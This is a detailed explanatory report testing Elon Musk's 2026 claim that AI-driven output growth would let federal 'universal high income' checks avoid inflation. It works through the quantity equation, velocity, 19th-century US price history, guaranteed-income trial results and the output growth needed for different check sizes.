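# Musk's claim that AI abundance makes a universal high income non-inflationary

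## What did Musk claim, and what do the terms mean?

Universal high income is Elon Musk's name for a regular federal payment to everyone, large enough to live well on without working. Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began contrasting the idea with a "basic" income in late 2023, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks*. His best-known statement of it is a two-sentence post from 17 April 2026 on X, the social network he owns. He called "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" the best way to deal with unemployment caused by artificial intelligence (AI). He then wrote that AI and robots would raise output "far in excess of the increase in the money supply", and concluded that "there will not be inflation".

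Both sentences appear in Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*, which also reports that Musk pinned the post to the top of his account. He published it shortly after midnight on a Friday, when it was still Thursday 16 April in California, so some writers date it to the 16th. Within hours it had more than 32 million views and 126,000 likes, according to The Washington Times (2026).

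Musk's very short post did not say how much people would receive, who would qualify, where the money would come from or when payments would start, and he has filled in little of this since. Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, examined Musk's July version and found no dollar figure, eligibility rule, funding mechanism, timetable or bill. The missing amount is probably the worst gap for judging the effect on prices, since a universal payment of $10,000 a month needs ten times as much money as a universal payment of $1,000.

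Musk's post combines three claims that could be true or false separately. The first is a forecast that AI will cause mass unemployment. The second is a policy judgment that federal checks are a better remedy than alternatives such as retraining or a public stake in AI companies. The third is that the checks will not cause inflation. Someone could accept the forecast about jobs and still expect the checks to raise prices, or could expect no effect on prices and still oppose the checks because they would make people dependent on the government. This report tests the claim about inflation and discusses the other two only where they bear on it.

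Musk's claim combines a rule and a forecast. The rule is that prices will not rise if output grows faster than the money supply. The forecast is that output will grow faster than the money supply, even counting the money paid out in checks. It helps to separate the two because Musk tends to defend the rule when people question the forecast.

### The terms

*Inflation* is a rise in the general price level, which is an average over everything people buy. If a household's usual shopping costs $100 one year and $103 the next, inflation is 3%. *Disinflation* means prices are still rising, but more slowly. *Deflation* means the price level is falling. The table shows the cost of the same $100 of shopping over two years. Prices rise by 3% in the first year in every row, and the rows differ only in the second year.

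| Second year | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation stays at 3% | $100.00 | $103.00 | $106.09 |
| Disinflation, to 1% | $100.00 | $103.00 | $104.03 |
| Deflation of 2% | $100.00 | $103.00 | $100.94 |

The difference between the last two rows matters in this debate. Pringle (2025), in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’ …*, points out that other commentators who expect AI to hold prices down generally mean disinflation. Musk usually predicts deflation, though at least once he has used the wrong word for it.

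The *money supply* is the stock of money that people and firms hold. The standard broad measure in the United States, M2, counts cash, bank deposits and retail money market funds. A person with $40 in a wallet, $900 in a bank account and $60 in a money market fund holds $1,000 of M2. If she also owns $500 of Tesla shares, those do not count, because she would have to sell them before she could spend the money.

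*Real output* is the quantity of goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for price changes. Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves at $2 each and takes in $200. If it sells 100 loaves at $2.20 the next year, it takes in 10% more, or $220, but its real output is unchanged. If it instead sells 110 loaves at $2, it also takes in $220, but its real output has risen by 10%.

A toy economy illustrates Musk's rule. Imagine an island that produces only bread. It bakes 500 loaves a year and has a money supply of $1,000, with each dollar spent once a year, so a loaf costs $2. Robots then raise output to 1,000 loaves a year, and the government prints $200 and distributes it to everyone. People now have $1,200 to spend on 1,000 loaves, so the price falls by 40%, to $1.20, even though the government has created money. The reasoning is valid if people spend each dollar about as often as before. The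 quantity equation, the standard formula linking money and prices, makes this condition explicit.

A *universal basic income*, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to everyone with no means test and no work requirement. With a UBI of $1,000 a month, a person with no job has $1,000, a cleaner who earns $2,000 has $3,000, and a surgeon who earns $30,000 has $31,000, all before tax. A means-tested benefit would pay the surgeon nothing and might shrink as the cleaner's wages rose. Fox Business describes UBI as support for a person's basic needs alongside a job, and universal high income as something that many of its promoters expect to remove the need for a job. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist, who has argued for decades for the highest UBI an economy can sustain, calls Musk's term little more than a rebranding. He reads "basic" as the base under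 whatever else a person earns, however high that base may be. He seems right about the mechanics, since both are unconditional cash. But the effect on inflation depends mostly on the size of the payment, so a separate name for a high one is of some use.

### From "no inflation" to "fighting deflation"

Musk made the monetary argument before the April post, in an interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath released on 30 November 2025. Fox Business' *Musk says AI and robotics are 'only' things that can solve massive …* quotes the passage at length. Musk said that AI and robotics were the only way out of the US national debt and would probably bring "significant deflation", because the government would be unable to expand the money supply as fast as machines expanded output. Asked why the country still had inflation, he answered that AI had not yet done enough for productivity, and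 that deficits of around $2 trillion a year were adding substantially to the money supply. He estimated that "goods and services growth will exceed money supply growth in about three years". That would be near the end of 2028, so the forecast can be checked against later inflation figures.

Musk blurred the difference between a deficit and new money. When the Treasury, the US finance ministry, borrows from savers, it spends dollars that already exist. The difference matters because the effect of universal checks on prices depends partly on whether borrowing or new money funds them. In this exchange, Musk treated deflation mostly as good news. Pringle quotes him as expecting interest rates to go to zero afterwards, which would make the debt "a smaller problem". Musk was not yet proposing checks as a remedy for price changes.

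Musk discussed both checks and deflation on 11 March 2026, when he spoke by video link to the Abundance Summit, a technology conference hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. A 59-second clip of the talk spread on X on 17 April, the same day as the post, and QOSHE's *Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income And Deflation* (2026) presented it as a recent interview. The transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2026) shows that the talk was five weeks old by then. In the clip, Musk says "We're basically just issuing money to people" and predicts that output will outgrow the money supply by so much "that effectively you have deflation". He then defines deflation as "the ratio of the outputs of goods and services to the money supply".

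Taken literally, that definition is wrong. The ratio of goods to money at one moment describes the price level, and deflation is a fall in that level. On the bread island, the initial ratio of half a loaf per dollar doesn't show whether bread was getting cheaper, but the rise to about 0.83 of a loaf does. Musk's wording has also varied. He had earlier described to Kamath the ratio of output to the *change* in the money supply, and by July he had inverted the fraction and called it inflation. These errors matter little in practice, because each time he goes on to compare growth rates, as the rule requires.

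At the same summit, he called an economy ten times its present size within ten years a "fairly comfortable prediction", barring a third world war (Brown, 2026). That works out at about 26% growth a year. He also told Diamandis that not all the possible outcomes were good, and put the chance of a very good one at about 80% or more. In the April post, he states without any of these reservations that AI "will" produce the goods and that there "will not" be inflation.

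Later on 17 April Musk posted a fuller explanation, which Brown reproduces. He started from the textbook view that, in a normal economy, issuing more money only raises the dollar price of what the economy already makes, and people "do NOT get more stuff". But if AI and robotics massively raise output, he wrote, "you actually MUST issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation". He presumably meant deflation, which is a fall in prices. Disinflation is a slowing of inflation, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tries to achieve whenever inflation is above its 2% target, so it would not be an urgent reason to issue money. Brown, who wants the Treasury to issue money directly and is sympathetic to the proposal, also takes him to mean falling prices.

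Musk's follow-up changed the argument more than its tone suggests. That morning he had claimed that the checks would not cause inflation, but by the end of the day he was claiming that they were necessary. The case for the second claim is that an economy flooded with goods needs new money to keep prices from collapsing, which is a separate argument with its own literature.

Other users asked how everyone could afford luxuries such as a penthouse. Musk replied that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want" because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "several" ordinarily means at least a thousandfold. His summit forecast was for a tenfold increase in a decade, but he attached no date to the larger figure.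 Anyone testing whether output will outpace the checks therefore has to choose between two forecasts that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

In June he returned to the subject in reply to a clip of Vice President JD Vance. The American Bazaar reports that the discussion was about government oversight of AI and quotes Musk as writing, "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury". Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* dates the post to 21 June and quotes his forecast that in an economy run by AI "we will desperately be fighting deflation". This went further than his reassurance two months earlier that prices would not rise, because he now treated falling prices as a danger and the checks as a way to fight it.

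Musk's longest public exchange about this claim was with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, in an interview released on Thursday 23 July (Gizmodo, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*). The quotations here come from a machine transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). Beddoes asked whether a universal income would have to be funded by higher taxes on capital. Musk said that the Treasury "should just simply issue people checks". She objected that checks not backed by revenue would cause inflation. He replied that inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services", and that if output rose by, say, a thousand percent, the government could create money "in the database" and still have deflation, so long as money grew more slowly than output.

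In Musk's example, output rises by 1,000%, which makes it eleven times as large. If the government made the money supply five times as large over the same period, there would be five-elevenths as much money per unit of goods, and prices would fall by about 55%, again assuming that people's spending habits didn't change. "It's just a statement of fact," Musk said, and he was close to right about the rule. Beddoes said she was perfectly willing to believe it and moved on to the politics of the transition. Neither of them discussed whether or when output will rise that much.

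This is also the closest Musk has come to a funding plan. Creating money in a database describes a money-financed payment, which the government covers with newly created money instead of taxes or borrowing from the public. The checks people associated with him a year earlier would have been funded by spending cuts. In February 2025, Barrington recalls, President Donald Trump talked of giving Americans 20% of whatever the Department of Government Efficiency, Musk's cost-cutting project, saved. Those payments were never made, but they might have reached $5,000 per taxpaying household if the project had hit its original target of $2 trillion. The 2026 proposal has no such savings to draw on and relies only on expected growth in output.

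Musk also told Beddoes that "money won't matter in 2036". In March, when Diamandis remarked that money was apparently losing its value just as Musk became a multi-trillionaire, Musk answered, "Yeah, pretty much". Fortune (2026) reported the exchange in June. Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* asks why anyone should send out checks if money does not matter, and suggests that the checks must be for the transition only. The transcript supports that reading, since Musk said, "I guess between now and then you'll need money, sure."

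If so, the inflation claim has to hold in the years before full abundance, when it is much harder to defend. People who lose their jobs to AI need the checks at once, but the extra goods arrive only after someone has built the robots, the factories and the power supply. Musk himself told Beddoes to expect "a bumpy road".

On 29 September, Musk repeated the prediction outside the White House, standing beside Trump. Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare than Elon Musk gets*, reports him saying that the most likely outcome is an "age of abundance" in which everyone has a high income, not just a basic one. He also promised everyone better medical care than he gets himself. When a reporter called out that people without a job would not have it, Musk answered that "jobs are going to change", as they always had. This forecast is milder than the one behind his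 April post, in which unemployment was the reason for the checks.

Across these statements, Musk changed the role he gave the checks. His prediction of deflation was not new, since he had told Kamath to expect it months before the April post. In November 2025 his argument did not include the checks. In the April post he said they would not cause inflation, by that evening he was calling them necessary, and in June he described them as part of a desperate struggle against falling prices.

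These statements mix two different predictions. In March and July, Musk says prices will fall even though the government is handing out money, while in the follow-up post he says they will fall unless it does. The earlier bread island example, with $200 of new money and bread down to $1.20, matches the March version. To keep the price from falling, the government would have to hand out $1,000, doubling the money supply just as the robots doubled the bread. Output would then be growing at the same rate as money, no longer "far in excess" of it. Any larger handout would raise prices. For example, $2,000 would bring the price of a loaf to $3.

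Musk could reply that the government will try to keep up and fail, which is roughly what he told Kamath. But that is hard to reconcile with what he told Beddoes. A government that creates money by changing a database can create as much as it likes, so it can keep prices from falling however many goods are produced. Whether prices fall, hold steady or rise would depend on the size of the checks, which Musk has never specified.

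## How did economists and others respond?

Musk's claim about inflation drew objections within hours, but many were largely about jobs. Fox Business wrote that "many economists" disagreed with him but quoted only one, Sanjeev Sanyal, a former principal economic adviser to India's Ministry of Finance. The article also cited Pratyush Rai, co-founder and chief executive of the start-up Merlin AI, and Andrew Yang, who popularized UBI during his 2020 run for the Democratic presidential nomination.

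Sanyal's former post gives him some authority on government budgets and on how economies adjust to change. Rai runs an AI company, so he should know what AI software can do, but that gives him no special insight into his objection, which was that people with high incomes would all compete for the same houses and land. Yang has experience promoting universal payments to voters. He wrote that "AI will wind up funding universal income" and that this should happen "ASAP", which Fox Business described as tepid support. He didn't mention prices, so he was supporting only the checks.

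One economist's post is weak evidence of what "many economists" think. Others did object, though mostly on different grounds from Sanyal's.

### Will AI leave people without work?

Sanyal said that AI would create new jobs in the medium term, as earlier technologies had, and would not raise output so far above money or demand that inflation disappeared. He also said that a universal high income would "bankrupt any government that attempts it". Business Today (2026) printed his reasoning, which Fox Business left out. Sanyal argued that Musk's forecasts wrongly assume a finite number of jobs and a finite set of things consumers want. People already have more than the wealthiest person of 1800 could have imagined, he wrote, so by that logic the 21st century should have neither jobs nor inflation.

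The comparison with 1800 works well for jobs. The lump-of-labor fallacy is economists' name for the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, and the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* reads Sanyal as accusing Musk of it. Another user asked what the new jobs would be, and Sanyal answered that nobody could forecast them, just as nobody in the late 19th century could guess what electricity would do. His own remedy was a flexible economy, with easy insolvency and a labor market that lets people move.

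The comparison works less well for prices. Output has soared since 1800, but prices have still risen, mainly because the stock of money grew even faster, as Musk's rule would predict. Sanyal also argued from what people want, but wants do not raise prices unless people have money to spend. The bread islanders might each want ten loaves a day, but a loaf would still cost $1.20 if they had no more money to spend. The comparison shows that abundance alone does not end inflation, but it does not show that inflation would continue if output grew faster than the stock of money.

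His third assertion does not follow from the other two, although he introduced it with "by the same token". Whether the checks would bankrupt a government depends on how it funds them.

If Sanyal's forecast about jobs is right, it undermines the reason for sending the checks but strengthens Musk's claim that they would not raise prices. People who move into new work keep producing, so output is higher than if they had stayed idle, and fewer of them need a large check.

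*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the historical argument at more length. It agrees that Musk is "almost certainly right that AI will put downward pressure on prices", but doesn't consider whether that pressure would outweigh the inflationary effect of the checks. It argues that mass unemployment won't follow, because machines have been taking over tasks for about 300 years while the number of jobs has kept rising. Its main example is translation, where AI lowered prices and people bought more translations, while translators specialized in legal and medical texts, used AI to work faster, or left the trade. That evidence dates from 2023, however, and is a poor guide to the effects of AI systems in late 2026.

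Arie Brish, a professor at St. Edward's University, gave a more recent example in *Elon Musk Lays Out 'the Best Way To Deal With Unemployment'* (Davis, 2026). Amazon ran about a million warehouse robots in 2025 and laid off around 14,000 people, yet its workforce grew by about 30,000. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed another 16,000 corporate job cuts in January 2026. US employers attributed more than 27,000 job cuts to AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Miami Herald. That was 40% more than a year earlier but still a tiny share of the workforce.

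People who expect mass unemployment reply that earlier machines replaced particular skills, and that an AI better than humans at everything could take the new jobs as well as the old ones. Reason answers that people value human company and will keep paying for it. Neither side can prove its case from history, because no earlier machine came close to doing everything. Widerquist notes that US unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s despite decades of automation, and says that the real damage has been low wages, inequality and insecurity. If he is right, there is a case for universal payments even if everyone who wants a job can find one.

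Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, called Musk's proposal "dystopian" on the day of the post, according to Business Today's *AI impact* (2026). He objected to its vision of machines doing nearly all paid work while governments pay people to keep consuming. He expected people to keep wanting human farmers, teachers, nurses and priests. Vembu also thought Musk was assuming that abundance would not make goods cheaper, and replied that competition would force prices down unless governments protected monopolies. He wrote that enforcing existing anti-monopoly law would be enough, and that governments could rethink copyright if necessary.

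Vembu misread Musk on this point, since Musk had been predicting deflation for months. The two men agree that prices would fall but disagree about how to respond. Vembu would let people's earnings buy more as prices fall, but that doesn't help someone who earns nothing. On the bread island, if the government printed no money, the robots would bring the price of a loaf down from $2 to $1. A baker who had lost his job to a robot and had no savings couldn't afford a loaf at either price. Vembu's alternative therefore depends on his belief that human work will survive.

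Before the April post, Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, had questioned Musk's timing, which matters more for inflation. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*, reports that she accepts that labor will eventually be fully automated but doubts that this will happen as soon as Musk thinks. AI software is quickly getting cheaper, but robots remain expensive and specialized. She said engineers have been improving machines since the industrial revolution, and further advances in such a mature field tend to be harder. She also thought companies were adopting AI more slowly than expected.

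If software replaces many accountants and programmers within a few years, but robots that can build houses or harvest fruit take decades, the first checks could arrive long before the extra goods. Musk answers that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, could multiply economic output by 10 to 100. More capable AI might also make robots easier to design at lower cost. But in June, Rogelberg (2026) still reported repeated delays in producing Optimus in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being*. Marinescu's remark about slow adoption dates from 2025 and may be out of date, but her point about robots has held up better.

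She does not oppose universal payments, and sees a basic income as a better safety net than US unemployment insurance for young people and the long-term unemployed. The insurance requires a record of past employment, so it can fail both groups. She also noted that taxing the companies that profit from AI would slow its adoption and give workers time to find other jobs. Slower adoption would also delay the extra output that Musk's inflation claim depends on.

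### Would the checks discourage work?

Reason also objects that unconditional cash leads people to work less, and to stop working altogether if the payments are generous enough. It calls this "a pretty robust finding" and argues that the timing makes it worse, because the checks would arrive just when people needed to look for new jobs. If Reason is right, the checks could raise prices by reducing output as well as by adding to spending.

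The best US evidence comes from a trial by the research group OpenResearch, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) analyzes the results. The trial gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, ending in October 2023. A control group of 2,000 similar people received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

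Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the control group. They worked one to two hours less a week and earned about $1,800 a year less, a drop of roughly 5%. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar the trial paid out, households earned about 28 cents less. Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs.

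Early reports made the effect look smaller. Workplace Insight's *If you offer people universal basic income, they work less* put the fall in employment at 2%, close to what the surveys alone still show. The 4.1-point figure is higher because it also uses state wage records, which show a larger drop. Luke Shaefer, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told The 19th (2024) that the first results ruled out the idea that people given money would "just quit work altogether". The revised results still rule it out. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* adds that recipients came to see work as more important, and argues that the money gave them more freedom to choose jobs that suited their families.

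Other trials had mixed results, but employment fell on average in the largest ones. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) reviewed 122 American pilots for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. Thirty assigned the payments at random and published results on employment. Employment rose by 0.8 points on average in these thirty, but individual results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20. Half of the thirty paid 151 people or fewer, and many lost touch with a large share of their participants. In the four that paid more than 500 people, employment fell by 3.2 points on average. The table shows those four and a German trial.

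| Trial | Payment | Recipients | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | $1,000 a month for a year | 3,202 | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $300–400 a month for under a year | 1,067 | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | 1,000 | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | about $450 a month for two years | 695 | −5 points |
| Germany | €1,200 a month for three years | 122 | about zero |

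Supporters of cash payments read the American pilots differently. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviewed more than 40 of them and found that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programs. The group campaigns for guaranteed income and paid for some early pilots. Its review also included studies without random assignment, and counting programs gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,000. The large trials are better evidence, although the Los Angeles trial lost more than half its participants before it ended.

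The German trial is the strongest result on the supporters' side. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found no effect on employment and only a small, statistically insignificant shift to part-time work. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) puts the resulting loss of government revenue at about €90 a month per recipient, or 7.5% of the payment. But only 122 people received the money, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. In a group that size, a fall in employment of four percentage points would be about five people, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

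The closest thing to a permanent universal payment is the annual dividend that Alaska sends every resident from its oil fund. Marinescu and Damon Jones found that it had roughly no effect on employment, but it was only $1,606 in 2019. For larger sums, Corinth and Mayhew cite a study of American lottery winners, whose earnings fell by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients' own earnings fell by about 16 cents per dollar. If Musk's checks came to $40,000 a year, those rates would imply that each worker's earnings would fall by between $6,400 and $20,800.

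That range is only a rough guide, because the recipients in these studies got money that the people around them did not. If everyone received a check and prices rose, each check would buy less and give people less reason to stop working. Corinth and Mayhew also warn against applying the pilots' results to a permanent national payment or to an economy that AI has transformed. The trials also can't show how checks affect inflation, because 1,000 people spread over 19 counties spend too little to change the general price level.

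Even so, the trials help show when the work objection matters. Suppose checks cut total output by 5%. The bread island, with robots and new money, would then have 950 loaves instead of 1,000, and a loaf would cost $1.26 instead of $1.20. The price would rise only once, and a tenfold increase in output would far outweigh that rise. In an economy growing by 2% or 3% a year, however, a 5% loss would cancel about two years of growth. Musk can fairly answer that nobody needs to work once robots do everything, but that answer doesn't cover the years before then, when the economy would still depend on human workers.

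### Four questions about money

Apart from the argument about jobs, the replies raise four questions about money and prices. Sanyal, Marinescu and Steve Hanke, a monetary economist at Johns Hopkins University, gave reasons to doubt that output will outgrow money in time, while The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* criticized Musk for reducing prices to a simple ratio. Widerquist, the financial planner Jay Zigmont and Marinescu asked who would pay, and Marinescu worries that the people who profit from AI will refuse. The Adelphi University economist Mariano Torres, Rai and the Henry George School of Social Science's *What Would Henry George Say?* asked which prices would rise even if most goods became cheap. Vembu asked what should happen if prices fall, a question that David Beckworth, a monetary economist at the Mercatus Center, has also addressed.

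## How fast would output have to grow for the checks not to raise prices?

If the government paid for the checks entirely with newly created money, US output would have to grow by about 18% a year for everyone to receive $1,000 a month without prices rising. For $50,000 a year each, output would have to grow by about 76% a year. In recent decades the US economy has usually grown by 2% or 3% a year. The 18% and 76% figures are this report's own calculations from round numbers, not published estimates. They use the quantity equation, which includes a term that Musk's rule leaves out.

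### The quantity equation

The equation has four terms:

MV = PY

M is the money supply, P is the price level and Y is real output. V is velocity, the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar on output. The left side is what buyers spend in a year and the right side is what sellers receive. Both are totals of the same transactions, so they are always equal.

On the bread island before the robots, M was $1,000, V was 1, P was $2 and Y was 500 loaves, so MV and PY both equaled $1,000. For the United States in 2026, PY (nominal GDP) is about $32 trillion and M2 is about $22.4 trillion, so velocity is about 1.43.

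Musk talks about growth rates, so the equation needs to be in that form. Suppose that over a year money grows by m, velocity by v, prices by π and output by g. Then

M(1 + m) × V(1 + v) = P(1 + π) × Y(1 + g)

Since MV equals PY, those terms cancel, leaving (1 + m)(1 + v) = (1 + π)(1 + g). Multiplying out the brackets produces the products mv and πg, which are tiny when the rates are small (5% of 3% is 0.15%). Without them, the equation becomes

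m + v ≈ π + g

Inflation is therefore roughly money growth plus velocity growth, minus output growth. If money grows by 5%, output grows by 3% and velocity doesn't change, prices rise by about 2%. This shortcut is inaccurate for large changes, which require the full version. When the island's money grew by 20% and its output by 100%, prices fell by 40%, but the shortcut gives a fall of 80%.

Musk's rule follows if velocity is steady. When v is zero, prices cannot rise unless m is greater than g, and this holds exactly however large the numbers are. Milton Friedman, the Nobel laureate who did most to revive this way of thinking, called inflation "always and everywhere a monetary phenomenon" (Fortune, 2022), which he explained as money growing faster than output.

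Steve Hanke is also a monetarist, and he calls the quantity theory "the truth, an identity". *Inflation jumps 8.5% to a 40-year high* (Tully, 2022) sets out the formula Hanke uses, which is the growth form above. By this formula, Musk's logic is right.

The equation always balances because economists calculate velocity by dividing nominal GDP by the money supply. If money doubled while prices and output stayed the same, velocity would have halved. Predicting prices from money also requires predicting velocity, and the quantity theory's central claim is that velocity is steady or at least moves predictably. The American Spectator had a point in objecting to Musk's "simple ratio", because a ratio of goods to money leaves out velocity.

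The quantity theory does fairly well over long periods. *The Simple Macroeconometrics of the Quantity Theory* (Stewart, 2021) tested it on a century of US data and found general support. Prices and money came closest to moving one for one with M2 as the measure of money, which is a good reason to use M2 here. But a relationship that holds over a century can be far off for several years, and Musk's claim has to hold during a transition of perhaps ten or twenty years.

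Hanke's own record shows both the strength and the weakness of the formula, since he correctly predicted that inflation would be high but overestimated how long it would stay high. In July 2021, when most forecasters saw little danger, he expected inflation of 6% to 9%, and it reached 8.5% the following March. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had told Congress that growth in the money supply "really doesn't have important implications", and blamed supply bottlenecks. Hanke answered that China, Japan and Switzerland had the same bottlenecks but little inflation, because they had not created so much money. He then predicted at least 6% inflation into 2024, but it was below 4% by the middle of 2023.

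### What moves velocity

The velocity of M2 was about 2.2 in 1997. It fell to about 1.1 in mid-2020, when Americans were stuck at home and could not easily spend their money, and has since recovered to about 1.4. A return to the 1997 level would raise total spending by more than half even if the money supply did not grow. Velocity can therefore matter as much as the growth rates Musk compares.

High interest rates are one reason dollars change hands faster. A household that can earn 5% on a Treasury bill will keep less in its checking account than one that can earn nothing, and it can only get rid of the money by passing it to someone else. The effect is weaker for M2, which includes savings accounts and money market funds that pay interest themselves.

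Pringle (2025) reports that Musk expects interest rates to go to zero once deflation begins. If he is right, people would be willing to hold more money, velocity would fall, and the government could create more money without raising prices. But this would happen only after prices had begun to fall, so it would not keep earlier checks from raising prices.

Expected price changes also affect how soon people spend. Someone who thinks a car will be cheaper next year has a reason to wait and leave the money in the bank, while someone who thinks it will cost more has a reason to buy now. Expectations therefore tend to push prices further in the direction they are already moving. In hyperinflations, prices typically rise even faster than the money supply because people don't want to hold the currency. If Americans came to believe that Congress would vote for a bigger check before every election,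 they might start spending faster before the extra money existed.

Velocity also depends on who receives the money, and universal checks go to everyone. Someone who has lost a job and has no savings will spend a $1,000 check within weeks, mostly on rent and food. A surgeon may leave it in a deposit account for years. Someone else might use it to repay a bank loan, which cancels a deposit and so removes the money altogether.

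In Musk's scenario, more people would be in the first position than are now, so velocity might rise. But the money they spend would go to the companies that own the AI and the robots, and those companies' shareholders might leave it unspent. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

Hanke compares inflation to an overflowing bathtub. The Federal Reserve and commercial banks pour money in through the tap. One drain is economic growth, because a larger economy needs more money, and the other is people's wish to hold more money. Whatever does not drain away spills over as inflation. In April 2022, he estimated that the money supply had grown by 40% since February 2020 and that the two drains had taken only 10 percentage points of that.

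Musk is betting that AI will make output grow enormously, which would hold prices down. A check program would push prices up at the same time by giving people more money to spend.

### Growth with falling prices, and growth with rising prices

The United States has had a period of rapid growth with falling prices. Between 1866 and 1897, railroads, steel and new farmland made the economy several times larger, and prices roughly halved. From 1897 to 1914, output grew about as fast, at roughly 4% a year, but prices rose about 2% a year.

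Growth was similar in the two periods, so it cannot explain why prices fell in one and rose in the other. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz explain the difference mainly by gold. After the Civil War the government limited the supply of paper money until the dollar regained its old value in gold in 1879. From then on the money supply depended on gold, which was scarce, partly because Germany and other countries were adopting it for their own currencies. In the 1890s miners opened the South African goldfields, and a new cyanide process let them extract gold from poor ore. The world's gold stock roughly doubled between 1890 and 1914, and the US money supply grew faster as a result.

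The growth form of the equation shows that changes in velocity also mattered. The figures below are approximate, and the velocity column is calculated from the other three.

| Period | Money | Output | Prices | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1879–1897 | +6% a year | +4% a year | −1% a year | −3% a year |
| 1897–1914 | +7.5% a year | +4% a year | +2% a year | −1.5% a year |

In the first row, money grew faster than output, but prices fell. Americans were opening bank accounts and holding more money relative to their incomes, so velocity dropped by about 3% a year. Someone applying Musk's rule in 1879 would have predicted inflation. Between the two periods, money growth rose by 1.5 points and inflation by about 3. Faster money growth therefore accounts for about half of the rise in inflation, and the slower fall in velocity accounts for the rest.

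This history mildly supports Musk's claim, since it shows that an economy can grow quickly for decades while prices fall. But growth lowered prices only because gold limited how much money anyone could create, and nothing similar limits the dollar today.

### How large a check could new money cover?

Let k be the money supply as a share of nominal GDP, and let s be the yearly cost of the checks as a share of the same GDP. If the government creates money to pay for all of them, the money supply grows in a year by the cost of the checks divided by the existing money supply:

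m = (s × GDP) ÷ (k × GDP) = s/k

If velocity is steady, output must grow at least as fast as the money supply to keep prices from rising, so g must be at least s/k. The largest program that new money can fund without raising prices is therefore s = k × g.

M2 is $22.4 trillion and GDP is $32 trillion, so k, the ratio of M2 to GDP, is 0.7. It is also 1 divided by velocity. The table shows how fast output would have to grow to keep three sizes of check from raising prices, if each of the roughly 340 million US residents, including children, received one.

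| Check per person | Yearly cost | Share of GDP (s) | Output growth needed (s/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 a month | $0.4 trillion | 1.3% | 1.8% a year |
| $1,000 a month | $4.1 trillion | 12.8% | 18% a year |
| $50,000 a year | $17 trillion | 53% | 76% a year |

A check of $100 a month looks possible even in an ordinary year. A check of $1,000 a month would need growth that the United States has reached only around 1941 to 1943, when the government was converting a half-idle economy to war production. The $50,000 payment is closer to what most people would call a "high" income, but it would need growth of 76% a year, which no large economy has ever reached.

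The next table starts from the growth rate. Each percentage point of growth makes room for about $55 a month per person.

| Output growth | Largest program (s) | Check per person | Check if bank lending adds 4% to money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2.1% of GDP | $165 a month | nothing |
| 10% a year | 7% of GDP | $550 a month | $330 a month |
| 30% a year | 21% of GDP | $1,650 a month | $1,430 a month |

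The last column accounts for the money that banks create. When a bank makes a loan, it credits the borrower's account with a new deposit, which is part of M2. In late 2025 M2 was growing by 4% to 5% a year without any universal checks. Lending on that scale uses up 4 or 5 points of output growth before the first check goes out, enough to absorb all the growth of a normal year. A boom would probably increase lending further, since companies borrow heavily to build data centers and robot factories.

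The Federal Reserve could help keep the checks from raising prices by restraining lending. It would have to do this mainly by raising interest rates, which would make mortgages and business loans more expensive and might slow the investment that Musk is relying on. Allowing prices to rise at the Fed's 2% target would also allow each check to be about $110 a month larger.

A larger allowance would come from a rise in k. In Japan, after decades of very low interest rates, M2 is about twice GDP. If Americans gradually came to hold twice as much money relative to their incomes, k would rise from 0.7 to 1.4 and velocity would halve. Spread over ten years, that change alone would let the government create an extra $2.2 trillion a year at today's GDP, or about $550 a month per person. But nobody can rely on it, because it would happen only once and prices would rise if people later decided to spend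 the money.

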